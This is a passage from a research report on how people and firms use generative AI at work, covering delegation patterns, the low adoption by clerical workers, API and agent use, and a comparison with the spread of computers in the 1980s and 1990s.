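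Appel and colleagues found that the share of automation was essentially unrelated to the schooling a prompt required. People were no more likely to hand over a demanding task outright than a simple one, although they gave Claude slightly more freedom on complex tasks. A fully automated task can still leave Claude little to decide, as in the researchers' example of translating a paragraph into French.

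Directing Claude to do a task and working through it with Claude seem to suit different stages of a task. Among O*NET tasks and groups of requests where directive use was most common, the prominent words included "create", "develop" and "draft". Where people worked through a task with Claude, the prominent words included "edit", "rewrite" and "revise". These words come from the names of tasks and groups of requests, so they are only a hint about what users typed.

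### Are people offloading the hard thinking?

*Cognitive offloading* means using something outside one's head, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental effort. Agarwal and colleagues interpret their results as cognitive offloading, in which people hand over the hard early stages of a task, such as brainstorming, and do the rest themselves. Their main evidence is that idea generation correlated more strongly with Claude use than any other single characteristic did. But that correlation is based on scores for whole tasks, which is the source of the problem with the marketing plan.

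Direct counts of requests for ideas are low. OpenAI's researchers put "creative ideation" in a category called practical guidance, along with tutoring, how-to advice, and health and beauty advice. Tutoring was 10.2% of all ChatGPT messages and 36% of the category, so the whole category was about 28% of messages. How-to advice was another 8.5%, which leaves less than 10% for creative ideation and health and beauty advice combined. In Microsoft's business chatbot, ideation and planning did not exceed 3% in any type of job. Creative thinking was a fairly common activity there, but its share of use was smaller than the number of people who do such work would suggest. Scientists also used Claude relatively little to generate ideas.

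Other evidence fits the offloading idea better. Making decisions and solving problems was among the most common goals in Microsoft's business data, with slightly more use than the size of the workforce would predict. The three-hour jobs in Anthropic's data are also too large to be only polishing. Use also differs by product. *AI in the Enterprise* found relatively more creative thinking in ChatGPT than in Microsoft's chatbot, and Claude.ai, which has many hobby writers, may be closer to ChatGPT.

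Counting requests also doesn't show how much each one matters. One request for campaign ideas may shape a marketing plan more than twenty requests to tidy its wording. Ideas could be the most important thing people get from AI even if they make up only 3% of requests.

On balance, the evidence from people's conversations with AI supports a more modest version of offloading. People hand over a good deal of effort, especially in drafting, rewording and coding, and they get advice on problems they are trying to solve. There is little evidence that they routinely leave the original ideas to AI.

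Which part of a task people hand to AI matters for predictions about jobs. Appel and colleagues estimated that the tasks people bring to Claude require 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. They calculated that most jobs would become less skilled if those tasks disappeared. Technical writers, for example, would lose the task of analysing developments in a field to decide what needs revising. But if technical writers do that analysis themselves and have Claude tidy up the result, they keep the skilled part of the task. Appel and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with teachers, since a conversation matched to giving a lecture may not shorten the lecture.

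A better test would be to rate the creativity of each request, as Anthropic already rates its difficulty, and compare that rating with the creativity score of the task it was matched to. None of the measures in the January 2026 report covers creativity.

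## Why routine office work shows little use

American receptionists report using generative AI less than janitors do. Across the four waves of the US survey, 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks used it for work, compared with 13.8% of janitors and building cleaners, although much of a receptionist's day goes on messages, questions and records. Bick and colleagues predicted a rate for each occupation from its ζ exposure score, which gives full weight to tasks that need additional software. Several clerical occupations fall far below their predictions:

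| Occupation | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Actual as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% | 14% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% | 28% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% | 35% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% | 48% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% | 49% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 61.0% | 34.4% | 56% |

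Three in ten customer service representatives use AI at work, so "little use" here means little for a desk job. Actual use also falls short of predicted use outside routine work. Operations research analysts, who build mathematical models to help organisations plan, have the same predicted rate as medical secretaries, but 33.0% actually use AI.

The ζ score probably accounts for part of the gap. A software developer can connect a language model to other programs, but only an employer can buy a system that connects one to a receptionist's switchboard. For clerical jobs, ζ therefore measures what a firm could do with AI more than what a worker can do with a chatbot. Two of the tasks that fall furthest below their predictions are operating communications equipment (3.6% actual against 27.5% predicted) and operating office equipment (4.1% against 18.4%).

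Bick and colleagues suggest several reasons why clerks might use AI less than its abilities allow, but they cannot tell from their survey which ones are right. Each reason would lead to a different pattern of who uses AI and where, and some of these patterns fit the evidence better than others.

### Software that already does the work

Office workers have little reason to ask a chatbot to do something that existing software, such as a payroll program, already does. Some of the usage data fit this explanation. In Claude conversations, Appel and colleagues found the travel agent's task of planning and selling itineraries, but not the tasks of issuing tickets and collecting payment, which booking systems and card terminals handle. In the US survey, no respondent who arranged deliveries or recorded repairs regularly used generative AI for those tasks, and many firms have dispatch or maintenance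 software for them.

One task on the travel agent's list does not fit the pattern. People use Claude to work out the cost of a trip, even though booking systems have applied the rules for that calculation for decades.

The survey's design is a bigger problem for the idea that older software already handles routine work. If software had taken over a task completely, workers would no longer report doing it, and the task would drop out of the calculation rather than lower an adoption rate. Older software can hold a rate down only where a person still does part of the work, such as typing figures into a form. Data entry keyers have jobs because nobody has fully automated reading the documents they work from, yet only about a quarter of them use generative AI. Checking documents for accuracy or compliance, which people in many offices still do by eye, has an adoption rate of 7.9%, against a predicted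 27.6%.

Comparing clerks who do the same task, some on modern systems and others on outdated ones, would help show whether good software is why clerks use AI so little. If it is, those with outdated systems should use AI more.

### Automation that surveys and chat logs miss

A firm can send its invoices to a language model through an API without any clerk opening a chatbot. This use does not appear in data on the chat product, and it may not appear in a survey either, because Bick and colleagues count only AI use that respondents know about. If the task is fully automated, the clerk no longer does it and cannot report using AI for it.

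In a million transcripts from Anthropic's API in August 2025, Appel and colleagues found that office and administrative tasks were the second-largest group, at roughly 10%, after computing at 44%. About 77% of all the transcripts showed automation and 12% showed augmentation. Automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of tasks on the API but in only 47% on Claude.ai. The 97% may be a little too high, because they counted a type of use as zero wherever privacy rules hid its share.

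By November 2025 the two products differed like this:

| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Use for work | 46% | 74% |
| Automation | 45% | about 75% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Computing tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Claude completed the task | 67% | 49% |

Programming makes up so much of API use that office work looks less common than it is among the other uses. Excluding computing, office tasks make up about 31% of API use (15 ÷ 48) and about 13% of Claude.ai use (8 ÷ 64). Another chapter of the same report gives API shares of 13% for office work and 46% for computing, which would make the API figure 24% instead of 31%. On either set of figures, office work's share of non-programming use is roughly twice as large on the API as on Claude.ai, or more.

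Some of these requests are routine. Appel and colleagues list sorting emails into preset categories (0.23% of API traffic), building and maintaining invoice-processing systems (0.24%), and managing calendars and appointments (0.16%). The largest item they name is writing personalised sales emails to other businesses (0.47%), which is closer to marketing than to clerical work. Anthropic (2026) reports that automated customer support, for example with payment and billing problems, is common in API traffic, and that the share used for automated sales outreach at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. A customer service representative who says she doesn't use AI may therefore work for a company whose AI software already answers many of the simpler customer questions.

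These figures are all shares of one company's traffic, so they do not show how much of the world's filing and form-filling is now done by language models. API traffic has also become a less clear indicator of back-office use. Its automation share fell sharply in the February 2026 data, when Claude Code accounted for a large part of the traffic. Hidden automation explains why routine tasks are missing from chat data better than it explains why clerks report so little use, because even complete API data could not explain why a clerk who still checks documents by hand does not ask a chatbot for help.

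### Confidential records and liability

Many clerical tasks involve records that an employer may not want in a chatbot. Bick and colleagues suspect that this limits use in medical work, and they say AI services that comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, could increase it.

Medical secretaries use AI much less than insurance claims clerks and customer service representatives, although all three have the same predicted rate. Bank tellers, who work with account details, also use it little. But claims clerks handle medical and financial information too, and they use AI more than any other clerical occupation in the table. Receptionists use it least, and many work in clinics but many do not.

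Professionals who handle confidential material use AI heavily, with survey rates of 79.7% for personal financial advisers and 85.4% for information security analysts. Their employers may provide approved tools, or their work may make confidentiality easier to protect. A financial adviser can ask a chatbot how a pension rule works without naming a client, or have it improve a paragraph that contains no figures. A claims clerk works on the client's particulars, so little of the task remains without them. If the second explanation is right, the same privacy rule would restrict routine processing much more than advice.

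One task in the survey also counts against the idea that rules are a barrier. Obtaining formal documentation or authorisation sounds like pure paperwork, yet 45.5% of people who do it use AI for it, against a predicted 9.3%. No other task exceeds its prediction by as much. Rules about what a form must contain may make people more willing to ask for help with it, but rules about who may see the contents are a likelier obstacle. An employer can remove that obstacle by buying a suitable tool, and in Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish surveys, employers' in-house chatbots raised adoption.

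### Little freedom to experiment

A clerk who works through a fixed sequence of screens has less room to try out a chatbot than someone who decides how to do their own job. Bick and colleagues suggest that autonomy explains why some occupations use AI more than their exposure scores predict. Chief executives, for example, have a usage rate of 79.7%, compared with a predicted 52.4%.

The rest of their list makes this harder to believe. Construction equipment operators (60.7% against a predicted 19.5%) and shuttle drivers and chauffeurs (55.9% against 30.1%) also use AI far more than predicted. Some drivers work for themselves, but an excavator operator on a building site follows someone else's plan. The European evidence is also weak, since freedom over one's own tasks made little difference in Henseke's data once the model controlled for other characteristics.

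Incentives may matter more than freedom in the narrow sense. Bick and colleagues mention that clerical workers may have weak incentives to adopt AI and may lack some of the technical skills that make it useful. Someone paid by the hour to process forms gains little from finishing early if they are then given more forms, whereas a consultant who finishes a report early can take on another client.

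Lack of practice could then keep use low. In February 2026, Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about four percentage points higher, after controlling for task, model, country and other differences. Early users may differ from later ones in other ways, so practice may not be the whole cause. People in better-paid work also seem to get more practice outside office hours. Anthropic found that tasks from clerical jobs and telemarketing make up a smaller share of work conversations on nights and weekends, while tasks from higher-paid occupations make up a larger share.

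An experiment could directly test whether a lack of freedom or skill is the main reason clerks make little use of generative AI. It would give randomly chosen clerks an approved chatbot, a few hours of training and permission to change how they work. If their use stayed near 10% or 20%, neither could be the main obstacle.

### Short tasks that have to be exact

A chatbot may also be a poor tool for much clerical work even when a clerk is allowed to use it. Suppose a clerk can key an invoice into the accounting system in two minutes. With a chatbot, the clerk spends one minute pasting in the invoice and asking for the right fields, another minute checking the answer, and half a minute copying it into the system. Even when the chatbot's answer is correct, the task takes thirty seconds longer.

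A clerk can't easily skip checking the model's invoices. If the model gets each field right 99% of the time and an invoice has twelve fields, it gets the whole invoice right 0.99¹² of the time, or 89%. About one invoice in nine has a mistake, and the clerk doesn't know which one. A marketing plan doesn't need that kind of accuracy, because a reader can see at a glance whether a paragraph is usable, and a slightly worse word does no harm.

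Brevity alone does not explain why people rarely use generative AI for routine office work. Editing is usually short work too, yet it is the most common writing help people ask ChatGPT for. Someone who wants an email edited already has the text on the screen, needs no other system, and can judge the result by reading it.

A model can save time on invoices if it is connected to the accounting system, so that it reads the invoices and fills in the fields itself and the clerk only has to check them. In an invented example, the connection takes 20 hours to set up and saves one minute per invoice. An office that handles 40 invoices a day recovers the setup time in 30 working days, while one that handles three a day needs 400. This difference illustrates why a large firm may automate a task that no individual clerk would bring to a chatbot, and why a small office may not.

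The price of the model itself seems to matter little in Anthropic's API data. Comparing similar tasks, Appel and colleagues found that use was only 0.29% lower for each 1% of extra cost, so a 10% price cut would raise use by about 3%. They think a bigger obstacle for complex tasks is getting the right information to the model, because firms often keep it scattered across systems and in people's heads. Invoices are in one place, but someone still has to connect them to the model.

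Reliability is harder to judge. In November 2025, Claude completed only about half of API tasks, succeeding on around 60% of those that take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that take five hours or more. These rates are far below what a payroll office would accept. However, the API sample consists of single requests and replies, so a step that looks like a failure may be part of a longer process that succeeded. The models have also improved since then.

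There is also direct evidence that generative AI can do the main clerical task. Only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers appeared in the Claude.ai data, but one of them, reading and entering data from source documents, takes up most of their time, and Claude had a high success rate on it. Appel and colleagues estimated that Claude could successfully do a larger part of the working day for data entry workers than for almost any other occupation. If most data entry workers do not use generative AI, the reason is probably not that it can't do the work.

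### What workers would like to hand over

Clerks might also avoid AI because they don't want it to do their work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about O*NET tasks that they perform themselves and that can be done on a computer. For each task, workers first considered how much they enjoyed it and whether automation might threaten their job. They then rated how much they would want AI to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

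Workers' average score for wanting to hand over a task was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. When workers gave a score of 3 or more, they could choose reasons. About 69% chose freeing up time for high-value work, 47% said the task was repetitive, and 26% said it was stressful. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a rank correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3.

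This is nearly the reverse of what Agarwal and colleagues found in the Claude data, where use was highest for creative, non-routine tasks. One reason for the difference is that wanting AI to take over a task completely is a much stronger wish than wanting help with it, and conversation data include both. Artists and designers in the study by Shao and colleagues often welcomed help with organising their work, but one insisted on "No content creation."

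Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation made up only 1.26% of Claude.ai use in the winter of 2024–25. They take this as a sign that usage data miss real demand, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. O*NET has task lists for roughly 900 occupations, so any ten would have about 1.1% of conversations if use were spread evenly. The ten look neglected mainly when compared with programming. Many of their workers may also have had no access to a suitable tool, and the question they were asked assumed that AI could do a task completely, which a chat product cannot.

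Distrust could still keep people from using AI. When asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% of workers expressed some fear or concern. Of those, 45% mentioned the accuracy or reliability of AI, or about one in eight of all workers surveyed. The sample came from online platforms and LinkedIn, so it probably contains few people who avoid computers.

Many people who use AI still want to be rid of tedious work. In a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 and linked to usage data from about 9,700 Claude users, just over half hoped that AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. More than half of the respondents work in computing or management and only 12% are women, so the result is weak evidence about clerks. It does show that people with demanding jobs also have routine work they would like to hand over.

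### Agents in the office

Newer products let them do so. An AI agent carries out a task over several steps, opening files and using other programs as it goes, which removes much of the pasting and copying that makes a chatbot slow for office work. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for people who do not program, in January 2026. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations between 11 and 31 May 2026:

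| Kind of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps (running software systems) and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |

The largest category, business operations, includes reconciling spreadsheets, building onboarding checklists and gathering scattered updates into one report. Much of this is the routine office work that seems to be missing from chat data. But the 33.4% figure overstates the amount of such work, because the classification has no separate categories for finance, marketing or human resources, and sessions from all three tend to end up under business operations.

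Anthropic's classifier also records the kind of work, not the user's occupation. The company's examples are a lawyer who has Cowork format and file documents, a hiring manager who has it schedule meetings, and a team lead who has it prepare slides, none of whom is a clerk. In some offices, a legal secretary would otherwise have done the lawyer's filing. AI could therefore take over much clerical work while the adoption rate among clerks stayed low, because the lawyer would appear in a survey as the user.

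The product also affects how much people delegate. Anthropic rated how much freedom users gave Claude to make decisions, and for 26 of 31 types of output, they gave it more in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, which were grouped together. People who had Claude write a blog post typically went through 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but gave a single instruction in Claude Code. The difference remained when the products ran on the same class of model. Cowork is also an agent, but it was in the group where users gave Claude less freedom, so using an agent does not automatically make people delegate everything.

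### The chat window and the technology

The low routineness of the tasks people bring to generative AI reflects chat products and the people who choose them more than what language models can do. Claude handles the main task of a data entry worker well, office tasks make up a quarter to a third of API use outside programming, and a third of Cowork sessions concern business operations. This use falls outside the consumer conversations that Agarwal and colleagues studied. A chat window suits work in which the user has the material at hand and can judge the answer by reading it, as is the case with much creative and analytical work.

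Limits of the technology explain part of the pattern. Language models make occasional errors that are hard to spot, while ordinary programs apply the same rule correctly every time. Employers therefore have good reason to keep using ordinary programs to calculate wages or post payments, even if AI becomes cheaper or more convenient. Agents make it easier to move records, but someone still has to check the ones that must be exact. Chatbots also can't do some clerical work, such as greeting visitors.

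These sources do not show how routine the work on the API or in Cowork is overall. Anthropic publishes API use by task, so a researcher could add Gemini's routineness scores and repeat the original calculation. Programming would still be about half of the traffic, and Gemini would probably rate most of it as non-routine, so the correlation between use and routineness could well remain negative. Without programming, the correlation would probably be weaker than in the chat data and might disappear.

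## Computers then and generative AI now

Economists often describe generative AI as a break with earlier automation. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, associate earlier waves with routine manual and rule-based work, and generative AI with language-intensive, analytical and creative tasks. But the evidence on computers comes from measuring which tasks people did less of after computers arrived, while the evidence on generative AI comes from measuring which tasks people use it for, as Handa and colleagues did with Claude conversations.

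The tasks a technology replaces can differ completely from the tasks people use it for. In a bank of the 1990s, software took over the interest calculations that clerks used to do, while analysts spent their days forecasting in spreadsheets. A fair comparison of computers and generative AI would compare the tasks people use each for, or the tasks each replaces, without mixing the two.

### Who used computers at work

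In October 1984, the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, asked employed people whether they directly used a computer for their job. It repeated the question five times up to 2003. Kominski (1988), in *Computer Use in the United States*, reported that 24.6% of employed adults did so in the first round. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, copied the question almost word for word and found that 26.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. The users had much in common:

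| Group | Used a computer at work, 1984 | Used generative AI at work, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 20.2% | 18.1% |
| Bachelor's degree | 42.5% | 36.2% |
| Graduate degree | 42.3% | 41.1% |
| Aged 18–29 | 24.8% | 28.7% |
| Aged 50–64 | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Men | 21.6% | 29.1% |
| Women | 29.6% | 23.5% |

In both years, graduates were about twice as likely as other workers to use the new technology. The gap in computer use persisted through at least 2003. Krueger's *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1991) reports that college graduates were 22 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to use a computer at work in 1984 and 29 points more likely in 1989. In 2003, 83.8% of people with at least a bachelor's degree used one at work, compared with 42.2% of high school graduates, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work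 in 2003* (2005). Europe has a similar gap for generative AI. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) cites EU figures showing that 48.7% of people with high formal education and 25.9% of those with a medium level used it for any purpose in 2025.

The main difference is that clerical workers were ahead in computer use but clearly aren't in generative AI use, and this shows in the figures for men and women. Women led in computer use because secretaries and other administrative staff, most of them women, were early and frequent users. Men lead in generative AI use. Part of that lead has nothing to do with clerical work, since Humlum and Vestergaard found a gap even among Danish coworkers with the same mix of tasks.

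The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a US government agency, tabulated later rounds of the computer survey by occupation. In 1993, by the figures of NCES, 76.7% of clerical and administrative support staff used a computer at work, ahead of managers (72.3%) and professionals (68.3%). The figures for all workers and for service workers come from NCES's *Percentage of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (2007). Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, give rates of generative AI use between February and August 2025. Dividing each group's rate by the rate for all workers makes the two technologies easier to compare:

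| Group | Computers, 1993 | Relative to all workers | Generative AI, 2025 | Relative to all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 72.3% | 1.6 | 54.1% | 1.6 |
| Clerical and office staff | 76.7% | 1.7 | 26.7% | 0.8 |
| Service workers | 23.2% | 0.5 | 19.1% | 0.5 |
| All workers | 45.8% | 1.0 | 34.9% | 1.0 |

Relative to the average for all workers, managers and service workers use generative AI almost exactly as much as they used computers in 1993. Office staff have fallen from well above the average to below it, and they now use generative AI about as often as blue-collar workers do (27.6%). Blue-collar workers have risen relative to the average. *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998) reports that 17.1% of them used a computer at work in 1993, compared with 46.6% of all workers.

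The boundaries of these groups have shifted over thirty years, which could explain small differences in the ratios but not a drop from 1.7 to 0.8. Evidence from Korea is a better reason for caution. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that Korean use is concentrated in professional, managerial and office jobs. "Office" there may include company staff whom an American survey would class as professionals, or Korean clerks may use AI more than American clerks do. If Korean clerks do use it more, the low American rate has more to do with American employers than with clerical work.

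In 1984, employers decided who got a computer. Office machines were expensive, and a firm that computerised its records put terminals in front of the clerks who kept them. Those clerks then needed a computer to do their jobs. Only about 5% of adults used one at home. Generative AI has spread largely through people's own use of cheap or free products, and about a third of American adults already used it outside work in 2024. A clerk today mostly has to think of opening a chatbot and be allowed to do so.

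According to Krueger, the survey's interviewers were told to count any hands-on use of a machine with a typewriter-like keyboard. This included personal computers and also terminals on mainframes, the large central computers that whole organisations shared. Firms had used mainframes extensively since around 1960, so the 1984 figures describe a technology that was already well established. The similarity between 25% in 1984 and 27% in 2024 is therefore partly a coincidence of which years are compared.

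### What people did with them

Clerks led in computer use, yet they were not the people who used computers most widely. NCES gives the share of computer users in each group who used particular kinds of program in 2003. Multiplying by the share who used a computer at all gives the percentage of the whole group:

| Used a computer at work for | Managers, business and finance | Professionals | Office and administrative support |
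|---|---|---|---|
| Word processing or desktop publishing | 65% | 59% | 49% |
| Spreadsheets or databases | 64% | 51% | 47% |
| Graphics or design | 29% | 31% | 14% |
| Programming | 15% | 17% | 8% |

Professionals were more than twice as likely as office staff to use a computer for design or for programming. A researcher who scored occupations for creativity in 2003 and compared the scores with computer use would probably have found a positive correlation, because cleaners, drivers and cooks score low on creativity and rarely used computers. That correlation would not have shown that computers were automating creative work.

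Autor and colleagues argued in 2003 that computers assist people in non-routine work, as a bibliographic search assists a lawyer, and people use what assists them. We would therefore expect heavy use of Claude for analytical and creative tasks if generative AI were simply a better computer. We would also expect it if AI were about to replace analysts, so usage figures cannot distinguish between the two. Clerks and managers both used computers heavily, clerks most of all, but clerks lost work to them while managers gained.

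In the usage data, generative AI differs from earlier computers in its low rate of use among clerks. Autor and colleagues found that industries with more routine work in 1960 had more computers in 1997. In the Claude data, more routine work is weakly associated with less use.

### How economists tested for replacement

To find out what computers replaced, Autor and colleagues needed to see tasks shrink where computers spread. Their main test had four parts:

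1. They gave each of 140 industries a score for each type of task in 1960, 1970, 1980, 1990 and 1998, based on the occupations of the people who worked there.
2. They measured how much computer use in each industry grew between 1984 and 1997, from the survey question described above.
3. For each decade, they estimated the link between the two with an equation of the form ΔT = α + φΔC. ΔT is the industry's change in a task score, ΔC is its growth in computer use, and α is the change to expect in an industry where computer use did not grow.
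4. They repeated the estimate for the 1960s, before computers could have had much effect.

Suppose computer use rises by 40 percentage points in insurance and by 10 in restaurants, while the score for routine cognitive work falls by 7 points in insurance and by 1 in restaurants. The extra 30 points of computer use in insurance go with an extra 6-point fall in the score, so φ is −0.2. The theory predicts a negative φ for routine work and a positive one for non-routine work, and Autor and colleagues found both. The fourth step tests another explanation, that some industries were already shedding routine work before they happened to buy computers. If so, φ would have been negative in the 1960s, but for routine cognitive work it was indistinguishable from zero. The pattern also held within education groups and within occupations.

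Equitable Growth's *New technologies, occupational tasks, and earnings inequality in the United States* describes a database of job advertisements printed in three newspapers between 1940 and 2000. The advertisements also show a broad move from routine to non-routine tasks since the 1960s, but within occupations rather than between them. By contrast, Autor and colleagues attributed only about two-fifths of the fall in routine cognitive work to changes within occupations, though that is probably an underestimate.

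The design has weaknesses, including the crude task scores, but it combines a record of what people do, a separate measure of who adopted the technology, and a comparison period from before the technology. These are hard to get together, and research on generative AI so far tends to have only one or two of them.

### The nearest tests for generative AI

Henseke examined whether adopting AI changes workers' tasks. The 2024 European survey asked whether new technology had removed some of a worker's tasks or added new ones, but did not single out AI. People in jobs that are already changing may be more likely to take up AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would mislead. Henseke instead used differences between countries in how widely people in similar occupations had adopted AI, and found no clearly detectable effect on either the loss or the creation of tasks.

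The test had little chance of finding one. About 12% of European workers used AI at the time. According to Henseke, roughly 8% of Danish chatbot users in Humlum and Vestergaard's later surveys said AI had given them entirely new tasks, and 17% did where employers actively promoted it. If 8% of AI users across Europe had also gained new tasks, they would have made up about one worker in a hundred (0.12 × 0.08), which a survey question about technology in general could easily miss.

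Experiments avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to adopt a tool. Henseke cites one by Dillon and colleagues (2025), in which workers who received Microsoft's Copilot spent less time on email but did the same number and mix of tasks as before. This is evidence against a single office tool rapidly changing what workers do, but it does not cover cases where an employer redesigns the work around the tool.

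Wang and colleagues studied about 9.4 million US job advertisements, sampled from more than 188 million posted between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and classify each task by whether generative AI could substantially cut the time it takes. By this measure, average exposure to generative AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

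The fall can come about in two ways. Suppose that half of all advertisements are for copywriters, with an exposure of 0.8, and half for site managers, with an exposure of 0.2, so that the average is 0.5. Later, copywriters are 40% of advertisements and their exposure has dropped to 0.7 because employers now ask them to run campaigns as well. The average is then 0.40:

- Hiring fewer copywriters at the old exposure accounts for −0.06.
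- Changing the copywriter's job at the old hiring mix accounts for −0.05.
- The overlap adds back 0.01, because the lower exposure now applies to fewer copywriters.

With this method, Wang and colleagues attributed 52% of the decline from the third quarter of 2023 onwards to hiring different kinds of workers, 39.5% to changes in the tasks of comparable jobs, and the rest to the overlap. Among senior jobs, hiring accounted for 70.8%. The 39.5% is close to the two-fifths that Autor and colleagues found within occupations. This may be a coincidence, since one figure concerns exposure to AI and the other routine work, but in both cases looking only at job titles would have missed a large part of the change.

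Only timing connects this decline to AI. Wang and colleagues note that it began around the time firms could first buy business versions of chatbots, but they had no measure of which employers used them and no baseline period like the 1960s in the research on computers. Exposure was already moving up and down before ChatGPT existed. The technology sector, whose jobs are among the most exposed, also cut hiring sharply in 2023 after a boom. Employers may also have started writing job advertisements with AI, which could change how tasks are described without changing the jobs.

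Studies disagree about generative AI's effect on employment. Wang and colleagues cite payroll records showing that employment in the most exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release. They also cite Iscenko and Millet (2026), who argue that the drop in entry-level hiring may reflect wider economic conditions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the reduction was 13% for US workers aged 22 to 25 and that effects in Denmark were negligible. They report that in Chinese job advertisements, employers asked more for creativity and problem-solving and less for documentation and design.

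These results don't show whether routine or non-routine work is shrinking, because the studies sort jobs by exposure to AI. Freelance markets offer more direct evidence. Demand there has fallen for writing and translation, which programmers in 2003 could not have reduced to rules. But replacement is unusually easy on a freelance platform, because the client buys one finished text and can get it elsewhere the same day, whereas an employee who writes reports also has other duties, such as attending the meetings the reports are about.

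Generative AI is also still new. Businesses used computers extensively by the 1960s, but the loss of routine cognitive work that Autor and colleagues linked to them came in later decades. A researcher in 1970 could reasonably have reported that computers did not change the content of jobs.

### Which jobs each technology seemed likely to affect

Forecasts of who will be affected by automation have shifted toward better-paid workers. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected well-paid and highly educated workers to be the safest. Webb (2020) compared AI with two older technologies on the same scale and reached a very different result.

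Webb picked out pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from patents and from the task descriptions in O*NET. He counted an occupation as more exposed to a technology if more of its tasks used pairs that are common in that technology's patents. Low-paid workers were the most exposed to robots, middle-paid workers to software, and highly paid, highly educated workers to AI.

Webb scored occupations for robots, software and AI with the same method, and could therefore check it against history. Between 1980 and 2010, employment and pay fell in occupations with high scores for robots or software, relative to other occupations. If AI has the same effect, the losses will fall on people near the top of the pay scale, which Webb estimated would narrow the gap between high and low earners.

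The AI in these patents was mostly machine learning for prediction and recognition, because Webb wrote before ChatGPT. Patents show what inventors thought worth protecting, which may differ from what people deploy. Webb's scores for older technologies did well when compared with what had already happened, but the AI score has no such record yet. So far, it predicts generative AI use across US occupations much less well than the best scores designed with language models in mind.

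Most newer estimates show greater exposure to generative AI in higher-paid jobs. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) found exposure to language models at all wage levels, but more of it in higher-paid jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared a range of exposure measures and found that they converge on high-wage occupations. In the job advertisements that Wang and colleagues studied, senior positions were more exposed than junior ones, and exposure was highest in finance, professional services and information.

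These averages hide the high exposure of some clerical jobs. On the ζ score, medical secretaries are as exposed as operations research analysts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also report that 8.5% of women's jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 3.9% of men's, which probably reflects the number of women in clerical work. According to the exposure scores, generative AI can be applied to routine office work, as software was, and also to professional work, which extends the older pattern but does not reverse it.

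### A break or a continuation

People who see a break with the computer era can point out that the 2003 argument depended on programmers having to write down every rule, a limit that does not apply to models that learn from examples. Some of the clearest signs of replacement are in writing and translation, which would not have counted as routine in 2003. Clerks, who were among the first workers affected by computers, rank near the bottom in the generative AI usage data. If Webb's historical pattern holds, the remaining effects will come slowly, as they did with software, and the lack of visible change in most jobs today is normal for the early years of such a shift.

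One argument that generative AI continues the pattern of earlier computers is that people ask it for edits, summaries and facts far more often than original ideas, so much of its help with demanding tasks is with their more mechanical parts. Bouquet and Sheffi labelled the tasks most directly exposed to chatbots as mostly routine cognitive ones. Firms that build AI into their own systems use it to sort email and process invoices, the kind of work that Autor and colleagues expected computers to take over. Professionals use AI heavily, as they used spreadsheets, and keep their jobs. On this view, the rate of use among clerks is low because of the chat interface and employers' rules, and it will rise when software for clerks has AI built in.

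This dispute is partly about what "routine" means. Someone who sees continuity can say that translation turned out to be routine, since a machine now does it. Jeong and Lee's index takes this approach, scoring tasks by how easily current technology can do them. Under that definition, automation always falls on routine work, so the claim of continuity cannot fail. Under the stricter 2003 definition, a task is routine if somebody can state its rules, and translators still cannot state theirs. By that test, the loss of translation work is a real departure from the earlier pattern, though so far it is confined to a few kinds of text that clients can buy by the piece.

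The two readings lead to different predictions for ordinary jobs. If the older pattern continues, non-routine analytical tasks should take up more of the working day in occupations that adopt AI, and routine tasks less, as happened in industries that adopted computers. If the pattern has broken, analytical tasks should begin to take up less of it. Researchers could come close to repeating the 2003 test with existing data. They could use Autor and Thompson's five classes to sort the tasks listed in the advertisements that Wang and colleagues collected into routine and non-routine, then join them to the adoption rates that Bick and colleagues publish for each occupation. The Chinese advertisements suggest that the answer may be mixed, since demand fell for both documentation, much of which follows a template, and design, which does not.
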